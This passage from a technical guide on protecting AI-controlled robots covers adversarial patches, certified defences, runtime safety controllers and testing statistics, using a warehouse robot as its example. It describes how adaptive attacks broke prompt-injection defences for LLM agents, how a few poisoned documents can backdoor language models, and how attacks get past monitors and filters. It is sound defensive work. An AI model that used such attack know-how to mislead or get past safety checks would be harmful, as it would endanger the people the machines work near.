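*minimise, over the weights θ, the average of [ maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all allowed δ ]*

If the search takes ten steps per image, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. The model also becomes less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. When the network designs matched exactly, the defended models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test.

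His figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same strong set of attacks. As of July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024. The leading model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, labels 78.8% of ordinary images correctly, but only 62.1% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4/255 of its full range. The best undefended model labels 91.0% of ordinary images correctly but would probably get almost none right under attack.

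On these figures, the defended model makes fewer mistakes only if attackers manipulate more than about one image in six. Such frequent attacks are unlikely in a warehouse, so adversarial training could cause more accidents than it prevents. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and an attacker would choose the image in which a person is standing in front of the robot. A maker could use the undefended model for navigation and detect people with equipment that doesn't depend on it.

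Training against one kind of attack also gives little assurance about others. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Judged by the worst result across all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. A robot maker worried about patches should train with patches rather than with imperceptible changes to every pixel, which are hard to produce with a printer.

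### Filters and independent sensors

An input filter is meant to remove the attack before the image reaches the model. Wang, Han and colleagues tested two simple filters in simulation. Their patch made the robot fail 81.0% of the time without a filter, 79.2% with image compression and 80.2% with blurring. Other filters look for regions with unusually noisy textures, but Han and colleagues' natural-looking pictures contain less of this texture.

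Comparing different sensors is more promising for the warehouse robot. A flat patch on a shelf may cause the camera model to mistake a person for empty floor, but it doesn't change the distance that the LiDAR measures to that person. The robot should drive only if both sensors report a clear path, although a false obstacle reported by either sensor would still stop it.

Adding cameras helps less, because the same pattern can fool all of them. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the ball lowered the success rate by 31 to 40 percentage points when all three cameras could see it, and by 14 to 19 points when only one could. The views from the other cameras helped, but the models still combined the misleading image with them instead of rejecting it.

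Attackers can also fool LiDAR if a neural network interprets its measurements, and researchers have 3D-printed objects that fool both camera and LiDAR models. For emergency stops, the robot can use a simpler rule, such as "stop if anything solid is within 1.5 metres". A clever pattern can't defeat that rule, though an attacker could still interfere with the laser.

### Certified robustness

The defences above have resisted the attacks tried against them. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output by more than a stated amount.

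One method builds a network that limits how much its outputs can change when its input changes. If no input change of a given size can move any label's score by more than a known amount, and the top label leads by more than twice that amount, no such change can alter the label. *LipNeXt* (2026) applies the method to models with up to billions of parameters and improves on earlier results in nearly every test. BRONet, an earlier model, correctly labelled 41.2% of images in a test with small photographs of 200 kinds of object. It could guarantee correct labels for 29.0% of the images against changes of total size 36/255, equivalent to altering one colour of a single pixel by 14% of its range, and for 12.1% against changes three times as large. A robot needs both higher accuracy and protection from much larger changes.

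Patches allow a different kind of proof, because they leave most of the image untouched. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, extended this idea from image labels to the movements of a robot. Their defence works with existing VLA models, and each decision goes through these steps:

1. The computer prepares K masks, each of which blanks out one square of the image. The squares overlap enough that any patch up to a chosen size lies completely under at least one of them.
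2. It applies the first mask and asks the model for a movement.
3. It keeps this mask in place, adds each of the K masks in turn as a second mask, and asks the model again every time.
4. If all these answers are close enough to the movement from step 2, the robot carries out that movement and the decision counts as certified. Otherwise the computer starts again with the next first mask.

The proof works because one of the second masks must cover the patch, wherever it is. The model's answer with that mask in place can't depend on the patch, and the certified movement is close to that answer. This holds regardless of how the attacker designed the patch, whether they knew about the defence, or whether the patch moves between decisions.

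Two good movements are rarely identical, so the check needs a definition of "close enough." Lu and colleagues recorded how much each pair of masks changes the model's movements when there is no attack, and used the 95th percentile as that pair's normal variation, Q. The check accepts a difference of up to τ × Q. They chose τ using a second set of attack-free runs. In their main tests, they allowed up to half of all attack-free runs to contain at least one uncertified decision. Allowing fewer would require a larger τ, which weakens the guarantee.

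### The limits of CertVLA

The guarantee covers one patch that fits inside a square of P × P pixels in each camera image. If the masks are M pixels wide and start s pixels apart, P can be at most M − s + 1. For an image 224 pixels wide, a 3 × 3 grid of masks can have M = 100 and s = 62, which gives P = 39. Each mask hides 20% of the image to protect against a patch that covers 3%. An 8 × 8 grid can protect against a slightly larger patch, P = 41, with masks that each hide 8%.

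More masks require more computation. In the worst case, the model runs K times with one mask and K² times with two:

| Masks (K) | Runs if the first mask passes | Runs in the worst case | Worst-case time at 50 ms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 4.5 seconds |
| 64 | 65 | 4,160 | 3.5 minutes |

The 50-millisecond figure is an assumption, and a GPU can process several masked images at once. Two masks hide the same pixels in either order, so storing the results could avoid nearly half of the runs. But with nine masks and without batching or stored results, the warehouse robot would travel up to nine metres while it waited for one decision. A robot arm can pause between movements much more easily.

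In simulation, Lu and colleagues defended four VLA models against patches. The defended models completed 83.5% to 94% of their tasks on average, and 61.75% to 94% with every decision certified. They then tested one model on a real robot arm, with ten trials in each condition. The model succeeded nine times without an attack, four times with a patch, and six times with the patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes had a certificate for every decision. With so few trials, the improvement from four to six could easily be chance.

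A certified movement isn't necessarily safe. Lu and colleagues state this limit and prove that the task will succeed only under the extra condition that movements close to the model's masked predictions are good enough to complete it. For the warehouse robot, this condition could fail even without an attack. Suppose a person is far enough away to fit under one mask. If the first mask covers them, the aisle looks empty whatever the second mask covers, so all the model's answers agree on driving ahead and the procedure certifies that dangerous decision. With any other first mask, the person is visible unless the second mask hides them, so the answers disagree and the procedure rejects the cautious ones.

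This problem doesn't arise in the same way when an arm picks up a bottle, because a model that can't see the bottle can't complete the task. This difference suggests that CertVLA suits tasks where the important objects are large or visible to several cameras, and that a driving robot needs a separate way to detect people.

The maker also has to decide what the robot does when no mask passes. In the published version, the robot carries out the best uncertified movement it has found, so an attacker who can't obtain a certificate may still cause harm. If the robot stopped instead, at the setting used in the main tests, up to half of its attack-free runs could include an unnecessary stop.

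### Why adaptive attackers broke earlier defences

Many published defences seemed to work because their inventors tested them with attacks designed for undefended models. Some of these defences only hid the information that such attacks use. For example, a filter can round pixel values so that a tiny change in a pixel has no measurable effect on the loss. A standard attack then can't calculate which way to change the pixel, but an image that fools the model still exists. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the filter, can replace it with a smooth approximation when searching for that image.

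In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used methods of this kind to get around seven of nine recently published defences. According to *Auto-ART*, other researchers later retested more than 50 defended models with a stronger standard attack and found that many were less robust than reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench now uses that attack on every model, but also asks for adaptive attacks in case new defences fit the standard test too closely.

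Defences against hostile text have had the same problem. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) examined eight defences meant to protect AI agents from instructions hidden in the material they read. The researchers designed an attack for each defence and broke all eight. The agents were software rather than robots, but a VLA model that reads signs faces much the same difficulty.

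Designing an adaptive attack used to require an expert. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether AI agents can break image defences on their own, and describes the task as hard but possible for the models of early 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so a maker should assume that attackers will have the help of such agents during the robot's ten years of service. A proof such as CertVLA's still holds if attackers get better tools, as long as the patch stays within the size limit.

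### What remains unprotected

| Attack | Most useful protection | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes to every pixel | Adversarial training | More than a third of images in the ImageNet test |
| One small patch | Certified masking, plus LiDAR | Slow decisions, and people hidden by a mask |
| Several patches, or a large one | LiDAR | Mistakes that LiDAR can't reveal, such as a misread sign |
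| Blur or interference across the image | Comparison with other sensors | Attacks on several sensors at once |
| Hostile instructions | A fixed list of jobs | Robots that must understand free speech |
| Poisoned training data | Control over who supplies data | Triggers that nobody thinks to test |

Poisoned data may be the hardest of these manipulations to detect. Signing the weights doesn't help, and ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor unless they include the trigger. The maker can record where each demonstration came from, limit how much any one source contributes, and train a second model without a suspect source to see whether the behaviour changes.

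The warehouse fleet is one such source, because the maker uses recordings from its 2,000 robots for training. An attacker who controls one robot supplies only 0.05% of the recordings, but that may be enough. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. The same number may not apply to robots, but the finding is a good reason for someone to review recordings before they enter the training set.

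Detecting an attack doesn't undo its effects. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a patch misled a robot arm for two seconds and then disappeared. Only 36.2% of the runs could still succeed, because the arm or the objects were in positions from which the model couldn't recover. When the researchers added errors of the same size without a patch, between 87% and 90% of the runs could still succeed.

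Wu and colleagues also trained an additional component to help the model recover while the patch was still in view. When this component took control 0.4 seconds after the attack began to have an effect, it raised the success rate from 7.7% to 47.4%. It helped much less when it took control later. The warehouse robot travels 80 centimetres in 0.4 seconds and four metres in two seconds, and the nearest worker is often less than four metres away.

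## Keeping the machine safe after the AI has been compromised

Some attacks will get past all the protections described so far, and the robot may be driving towards a worker before anything detects the attack. The safety controller checks only whether the next movement is dangerous, so it doesn't need to detect the attack. It works the same way whether the AI model has made a mistake, contains a backdoor or is controlled by an attacker.

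### A complex controller and a simple one

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a machine's behaviour while it operates. The idea is older than modern AI. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates its use in process control to about 20 years earlier.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture's three parts. A high-performance controller, now often a neural network, normally runs the machine. A much simpler safe controller can stop the machine or bring it back to a stable state. A monitor selects which of the two has control. In the warehouse robot, the safety controller contains both the monitor and the safe controller.

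The safe controller doesn't need to be able to do the AI's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the AI proposes actions but its authority to carry them out depends on the monitor. The robot's safety controller can prevent a collision on the way to the loading dock without any information about where the dock is.

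The monitor repeats the same procedure many times a second:

1. It predicts where the AI's next command would take the machine.
2. If the safe controller could still bring the machine to safety from there, the monitor lets the command through.
3. Otherwise it ignores the command and gives control to the safe controller.
4. It returns control to the AI only when the machine is well inside the safe region.

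The last step prevents rapid switching back and forth. Nesti and colleagues tested this on a motorized arm that balances a pendulum. They used an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the safe controller can certainly recover. The safe controller took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. To save computing time, they checked the current state instead of the predicted one. They warn that a single bad command could in principle carry a machine past the point of recovery, so other designers should consider checking the predicted state.

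### Stopping distance and the safety margin

For the warehouse robot, "could still bring the machine to safety" means that it could stop before reaching a person. If the robot has speed v, a delay t before the brakes act, and braking a, it needs this much room:

*stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)*

At its full speed of 2 m/s, the robot travels 0.6 metres during the 0.3-second delay before the brakes act and another 1.0 metre while braking at 2 m/s², or 1.6 metres in total. The LiDAR rule suggested earlier, to stop for anything within 1.5 metres, would therefore stop the robot 10 centimetres too late.

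The person may also be moving. The robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers about 2.1 metres in that time, so the robot has to begin to stop when they are 3.7 metres apart. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot alone needs 2.6 metres to stop.

A monitor that only switches controllers would let the robot drive at full speed up to this limit and then brake hard. A control barrier function slows it down more gradually, by limiting how much of the safety margin each command may use up:

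*h(next x) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(x)*

Here x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. The function h(x) is the safety margin, which is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the machine may use up in one step. If the AI's command would break the condition, a program called a safety filter replaces it with the closest command that meets the condition.

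Suppose the margin h is the distance to a stationary person minus the stopping distance, γ is 0.1, and the filter checks ten times a second. At 3.6 metres, the margin is 3.6 − 1.6 = 2.0 metres. One more step at full speed brings the robot 0.2 metres closer and leaves a margin of 1.8 metres, exactly the 90% that the condition requires. Another step at full speed would leave 1.6 metres, but the condition now requires 1.62, so the filter begins to slow the robot.

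### Why the safety controller needs its own sensors, power and code

Suppose an attacker makes the safety controller read a speed of 1 m/s when the robot is moving at 2 m/s. The controller calculates a stopping distance of 0.3 × 1 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.55 metres and doesn't trigger the brakes until the person is that close. The robot then travels 0.6 metres before the brakes act, so it hits the person at full speed even though the rule and the code are both correct.

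*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this problem on a real drone. An ordinary barrier-function filter was supposed to keep the drone inside a square six metres wide. Three of the four kinds of false position data tested took it out of the square while the filter was running.

The improved filter receives two readings of each position and speed. It compares recent readings with the drone's past commands, works out every state the drone could plausibly be in if one measurement is false, and allows only commands that are safe in all of them. If no such command exists, it orders the drone to hold still. This kept the drone inside the square. However, the second set of readings was a copy of the first, altered in software, so the experiment didn't test two real sensors, which would disagree a little even without an attack.

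The warehouse robot can use a cruder version. Its safety controller is wired directly to two speed sensors and two distance sensors, and always uses the higher speed and the shorter distance. An attacker then has to falsify the readings from both sensors in a pair to hide a danger, though falsifying one is enough to cause an unnecessary stop.

The AI computer should not be able to switch off the safety controller's power supply, because an attacker who controlled the computer could then remove the protection first. The robot should have spring-applied brakes that electricity holds open, so that it stops if it loses power. The safety controller's code and speed limit also need their own signing key, as in the robot's ten-year key plan.

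Nesti and colleagues built much of this into a small rover. Only the rover's safe side reads the LiDAR and drives the motors. It also passes the measured distances to the neural network, whose side has the camera and the internet connection. Both sides run on the same board, separated by software, which saves space and power. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared failures can defeat several safeguards at once. That is a good reason to give the warehouse robot's safety controller its own chip.

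### Harms that a simple rule cannot catch

A simple rule works when a measurement can show the danger. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) lists the usual limits for robot arms: how far a joint may turn, how much torque it may apply and which regions are free of obstacles. But an arm can stay within all these limits and still do the wrong thing.

| Danger | Simple check | What still gets through |
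|---|---|---|
| Driving into someone | Speed and distance | Someone who steps out from behind a shelf |
| Crushing someone with the lift | Force on the lift | A load left in front of an emergency exit |
| Entering a forbidden area | Position against a map | A plausible but wrong route through permitted aisles |
| Overdose from an infusion pump | Maximum flow rate | The wrong drug at a permitted rate |

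The wrong drug is the hardest error to catch because the pump moves normally. Catching it requires a check with separate information, such as a scanner that compares the label on the bag with the patient's prescription.

Some researchers instead train a second neural network to recognize unusual behaviour. According to *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, such monitors mainly look for departures from normal operation, so they don't cover inputs that an attacker has designed to look normal. A text filter on the robot's instructions doesn't check what the motors will do, and Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. A machine that takes spoken orders therefore needs both a behaviour monitor and an instruction filter.

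### Evidence from an F-16, a rover and a humanoid

The most demanding published trial took place in the air. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a filter based on control barrier functions on a modified F-16 fighter. It mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command*

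λ is almost 0 far from any limit, and the pilot flies normally. λ rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

The team ran 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, in which the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. In one, the pilot tried to fly above 22,700 feet and then below 18,700, and the filter kept the aircraft between those altitudes. The team counts all 14 tests as successes, although the aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because the filter's model simplified how the aircraft responds.

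A hostile pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a compromised AI because the filter treats their commands the same way. But the pilot didn't falsify the sensors or use a computer to search for weaknesses in the filter.

Automatic ground collision avoidance, already in regular service on F-16s, predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls it level and pulls up. Its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. It mainly protects pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented, so its record shows that an automatic override can work in daily use, but not that such a system resists attack.

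Nesti and colleagues' rover is closer to the warehouse robot. As it approaches an obstacle, its safe side limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person allows it to continue. When the researchers ordered the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, it didn't hit it. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds. They also imitated an attack by doubling the neural network's speed commands. The rover still finished its 20-metre course, and the safe side slowed it near the walls. They acknowledge that this wasn't a proper cyberattack, because nobody tried to break out of the network's side of the computer.

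Results for humanoid robots are much worse. In *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker needs only an ordinary user's access. They ask the robot to do a harmless extra task in the middle of another one, which leaves an arm in a position or at a speed from which the filter can't prevent a collision when the original task resumes.

Bao and colleagues found such attacks against all seven filters they tested, and reproduced one attack per filter on a real Unitree G1 robot. In simulated scenes they already knew were vulnerable, 65.5% of the extra tasks chosen by their search program made the robot collide or get stuck, compared with 35.2% of tasks chosen at random. The attacker needs an accurate simulation of the robot and its surroundings, and in the tests behind the real-robot attacks, the researchers also chose where to put the obstacle. These figures therefore don't measure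 how often an attack would work in an ordinary room.

In the case studied most closely, the filter reacted, but its setting for how fast to move away from an obstacle was too low for the speed of the arm. Raising the setting prevented the collision, but raising it further made the arm collide again because the filter then commanded movements that the arm couldn't make. The filters account for only the next step, so they may avoid an immediate problem by moving the robot into a worse one.

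The warehouse robot has one emergency action, braking in a straight line, and an engineer can test it at every speed and load. A humanoid has dozens of joints and may fall over if it stops. This difference supports Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep a protection simple, but engineers can follow that advice only if the machine itself is simple enough.

### When stopping is dangerous

A warehouse robot is usually safe once it stops, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle. A driver approaching it at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 45 + 75 = 120 metres to stop. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and a ventilator that stops may kill the patient.

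On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the company. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a stop intended to minimize risk. Drivers behind them hit several of the cars, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

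Baidu still hadn't published a detailed cause when part of the service restarted in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China had meanwhile suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months. Nobody has reported an attack. But if the cars stopped because they lost their connection, anyone able to cut that connection could have stopped them too. A draft Chinese standard would require a car to handle a lost connection with its own equipment.

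The alternative is a reduced mode, in which the machine runs more slowly and does less. A car might drive to the hard shoulder at low speed. The warehouse robot could creep to the nearest parking bay at 0.3 m/s. At that speed it needs only 11 centimetres to stop and has 13.5 joules of kinetic energy instead of 600.

The drawback of a reduced mode is that it needs software that can steer, and in a car this software must also recognize lanes and other vehicles, which makes it too complex for an engineer to fully verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design in which the backup software doesn't have to be correct, but must keep proposing a complete series of commands that ends in a safe state. A small checker tests each series before the AI may act, and if a new one fails, the machine carries out the last one that passed. The maker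 has to verify only the checker, but the checker still needs accurate sensors and an accurate model of the vehicle.

The program that slowly drives the warehouse robot to its parking bay can run outside the safety controller, which checks the program's commands like any others. If the sensors disagree or the path is blocked, the robot stays where it is.

### Protective stops as a target

A safety controller that stops the robot whenever it cannot confirm that moving is safe gives an attacker an easy way to disrupt a warehouse. A laser pointed at the scanner, a jammed radio link or a box pushed into an aisle may be enough. If someone has to walk over and restart the robot after each stop, and this takes three minutes, an attacker who causes 20 stops an hour keeps it out of service for the whole hour. If the robot instead restarts by itself once the aisle has been clear for five seconds, the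 same 20 stops add up to less than two minutes of waiting, plus the time the obstacle was there.

Automatic restart is reasonable if the machine stopped for something still at a distance. After a collision or a sensor disagreement, a person should check the area before the machine restarts, because someone may be lying where the scanner can't see them. The AI computer should not be able to cancel the stop in either case.

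The maker can also reduce how many robots one attack can stop. A robot that loses its wireless link can finish its job using its own sensors, as the earlier attestation plan allows. If three robots stop at the same shelf, the fleet server can reroute the others and alert a worker to check the shelf. The server may also signal the whole fleet to park, but the robots should park where they leave aisles and exits clear, and the warehouse stop button should still work immediately.

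A robot should not ignore stops that come too often, because an attacker could then trigger false alarms until it no longer reacted to a real person. For humanoids, Bao and colleagues suggest refusing to insert new tasks into work already scheduled, and developing emergency stops that adapt to the robot's posture, since a fixed stop can make it fall.

### The cost of conservative limits

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues object in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) that fixed thresholds and simple replacement controllers work for many kinds of AI but limit what the AI can do. For example, if the warehouse robot covers a fifth of its route near people and has to halve its speed there, each trip takes 20% longer. Nesti and colleagues faced the same problem in their corridor, which was only about two metres wide. They made the safety zones at the rover's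 sides smaller than those in front because larger side zones would have caused too many false stops.

One reply is that a well-designed filter interferes only near a limit. The F-16's pilot had normal control elsewhere. However, the filter began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to.

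Better hardware also lets the robot drive closer to obstacles without loss of safety. Cutting the delay from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds reduces the stopping distance at full speed from 1.6 to 1.2 metres.

Another option is to train the AI to stay away from the limits. In early Simplex designs, the safe controller kept control permanently once it took over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural network and retrains it during operation so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals. This is attractive when the unsafe proposals are ordinary errors. But an attacker who causes them also supplies some of the retraining data, so the warehouse robot's maker should retrain only through its usual data review and signed updates.

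The machine will still lose some speed, and the maker should tell customers this before they buy. Otherwise, a warehouse manager who expected 2 m/s everywhere may look for a way to switch off the safety controller.

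## Testing whether the protections hold

The threat analysis did not rely on the warehouse robot's safety controller because nobody had tested it. The maker now needs evidence that the controller and the other protections work against someone trying to defeat them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that surviving random faults does not provide this evidence.

### Six tests, from the drawings to the warehouse

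It makes sense to begin with the cheapest tests, since a flaw costs far less to correct in a drawing than in 2,000 robots.

In a design review, engineers who didn't design the robot trace each attack path in the threat analysis through the drawings and check whether something blocks it. They might find that nothing stops the AI computer from switching off the safety controller's power. Because they work from drawings, they can't tell whether the factory built the robot as drawn.

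Code analysis comes next. One program searches the source code for known types of mistakes, and another, called a fuzzer, sends the running software millions of malformed messages to see which ones make it crash. A fuzzer that tried a block count of 17 could have exposed the bug in NVIDIA's graphics driver. Neither program will find a backdoor in the AI model, because the backdoor is in the weights and the code that runs them is correct.

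In penetration testing, specialists try to break in from an agreed starting point, such as the warehouse's wireless network or a repair visit. If they succeed, the route exists, but a failure depends on their skill and how long they had. Failing for two weeks is little evidence that an attacker with six months would also fail.

Fault injection tests the chip, for instance by glitching its power supply while it checks a signature. The useful result is how many attempts and hours a bypass takes on that exact version of the chip. Testers may destroy several boards, so the maker should supply spares.

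To test the AI model against adaptive attacks, the maker gives testers the weights and a full description of the defences, and the testers design new attacks to get around those defences. This shows whether a defence works only while it stays secret, but not what the robot would do.

Finally, the testers attack the complete robot while it drives with every protection switched on. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends starting in a simulator, then adding real sensors, and only then moving to a real robot. For dangerous tests, it advises a safety cage, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. But the warehouse robot can stop from 0.3 m/s within 11 centimetres, so a slow test could miss a controller that brakes too late at 2 m/s. The maker therefore also needs to drive the robot at a dummy at full speed, with nobody inside the fence.

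*BadWAM* (2026) presents an attack on robot control models but does not test it on physical robots, because the consequences could not be limited in advance. That is a sensible choice for researchers, but if a robot's manufacturer also skips physical testing, the first attack on a physical robot may happen in a customer's warehouse.

Testers should record a robot's computing load and delays as well as its path. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports the effects of five kinds of attack on small cars' steering, computing load and delay. Attacks that delayed or dropped camera images slowed the system but hardly changed the steering. Tampering with the steering commands sent the car off course with almost no extra computing, so a monitor that tracked only computing load would have missed this more dangerous attack.

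### Why fooling the model is not the same as hurting someone

A patch that fools the AI model hurts someone only if the mistake gets through tracking, planning and the safety controller while a person is in the way. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore counts a system-level attack as successful only if the model's mistake makes the whole system fail. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on driving AI, found that 74.6% of the studies tested only the AI component, not the whole system.

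Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether altering stop signs to fool AI detectors makes a car run them. They filmed altered signs on a real road, recorded how often four detectors recognized them, and put those rates into a driving simulator with complete tracking, planning and control software. The most successful attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time, yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign, because the detectors still recognized the signs often enough for it to brake in time.

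The 71.2% is also misleading because it is an average over distances of up to 45 metres, and this detector recognized almost no stop signs beyond 20 metres, altered or not. Over the same distances, the detector missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time on average, so the attack added only about five percentage points. *ReasonBreak* (2026) avoids this error in its simulated drives by counting only the deviation beyond what occurs without an attack.

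But the result doesn't show that the car was safe. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks with the whole car in mind, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points. Laboratory success rates can also be too low. In the later test of production cars, Wang and colleagues found that one attack worked every time on one car, although its inventors had reported a success rate below 20%.

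Testers should report a separate attack success rate for each stage, because a single rate can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose they run 100 trials with an adversarial patch on the shelf. The model overlooks the test dummy in 60 of them, the planner sends the robot towards it in 40, and the safety controller stops the robot before contact in all 40. The attack's success rate is 60% against the model and 0% against the robot as a whole.

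Tests should distinguish between kinds of failure. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports collisions, departures from the road and stalled cars separately, because stalling is usually less serious than leaving the road.

The maker has to test both protections together, because an attacker can make their failures coincide by putting the patch where the LiDAR also has a poor view. If the patch causes the model to fail 60% of the time and the safety controller misses one person in 100, multiplying the two gives the correct rate of harm, 0.6%, only if the failures are independent.

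### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the testers attack the complete robot 300 times and it never touches the dummy. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failed attacks in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. For any large number of attacks without a success, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks.

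If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the maker would need a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 5,840 attempts without a success, compared with about 300 for a 1% rate. At five minutes per attempt, 300 attempts take 25 hours and 5,840 take about 61 eight-hour days.

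The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. They are not independent if the testers printed ten patches, tried each one 30 times, and each patch either always works on this robot or never does. In that case they have tested only ten attacks, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. The maker would learn more from testing thirty new patches than from running the same patch thirty more times.

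Published experiments on physical robots are often very small. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used 15 physical trials for each condition. Even if all 15 attacks in such a test failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 18%.

The 1% and 63% figures don't cover new kinds of attack or account for an attacker who finds a pattern that works and uses it every time instead of picking patterns at random. Certified robustness can cover untried attacks, but only within its stated limits. The test figures are useful for comparing two versions of the robot or checking that a repair worked, but they can't predict how many people an attacker will injure.

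### What existing certificates cover

A robot maker can buy parts that an outside laboratory has already tested. Common Criteria is an international standard under which a product's maker writes down its security claims and a laboratory checks them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the rules for the EU's version, the EUCC scheme. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025.

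The industry association GlobalPlatform developed SESIP, a method for evaluating components of connected products, to reduce the cost of certification. SESIP became the European standard EN 17927 in 2023. FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and checks signatures. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) sets out how a module gets and keeps its validation.

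| | EUCC | SESIP | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory examines | The maker's security claims for a product or part of one | The security functions of a chip, operating system or other component | The cryptographic module only |
| Who approves the result | A certification body | A certification body | NIST and its Canadian partner |
| Cost | The laboratory's and certification body's charges | The same, less any savings from reused results | The laboratory's charge, plus $16,000 to $19,000 to NIST |
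| After a small change | A maintenance report and no new certificate | The laboratory can reuse results for unchanged parts | A partial retest if under 30% of the security features changed |
| After a large change | A re-evaluation | A new evaluation of the changed parts | A full submission |

EUCC certificates have two levels, "substantial" and "high", and the maker can't assess its own product for either. The level depends on how strong an attack the laboratory tried, on a scale from 1 to 5. Strengths 4 and 5 are normally available only for smart cards, similar chips, secure hardware boxes and a few other listed products. The robot's security chip could qualify for these, but the whole robot probably couldn't.

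Comparable public figures for the total cost of EUCC and SESIP are hard to find. For FIPS 140-3, ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the process can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. That estimate relies on an outdated assumption of a nearly two-year queue at NIST. One Amazon module listed in May 2025 spent 301 days in the first stage of that queue, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. On 24 November 2026, only 12 of the 174 modules on NIST's *Modules In Process List* were waiting for review to begin, and eight of those had waited less than a month.

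Security updates complicate any certification because the laboratory tested the old version. Under FIPS 140-3, NIST charges $2,500 to review the repair of a published vulnerability, and the flawed version normally loses its validation once NIST approves the repaired one. Until then, a customer who must use a validated module has to either keep using the version with the known flaw or install a repaired version that NIST hasn't yet approved.

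EUCC lets a maker release a patch for a critical vulnerability immediately if the laboratory has checked the maker's patching procedure as part of the certification. The maker then has five working days to submit the patch for re-evaluation.

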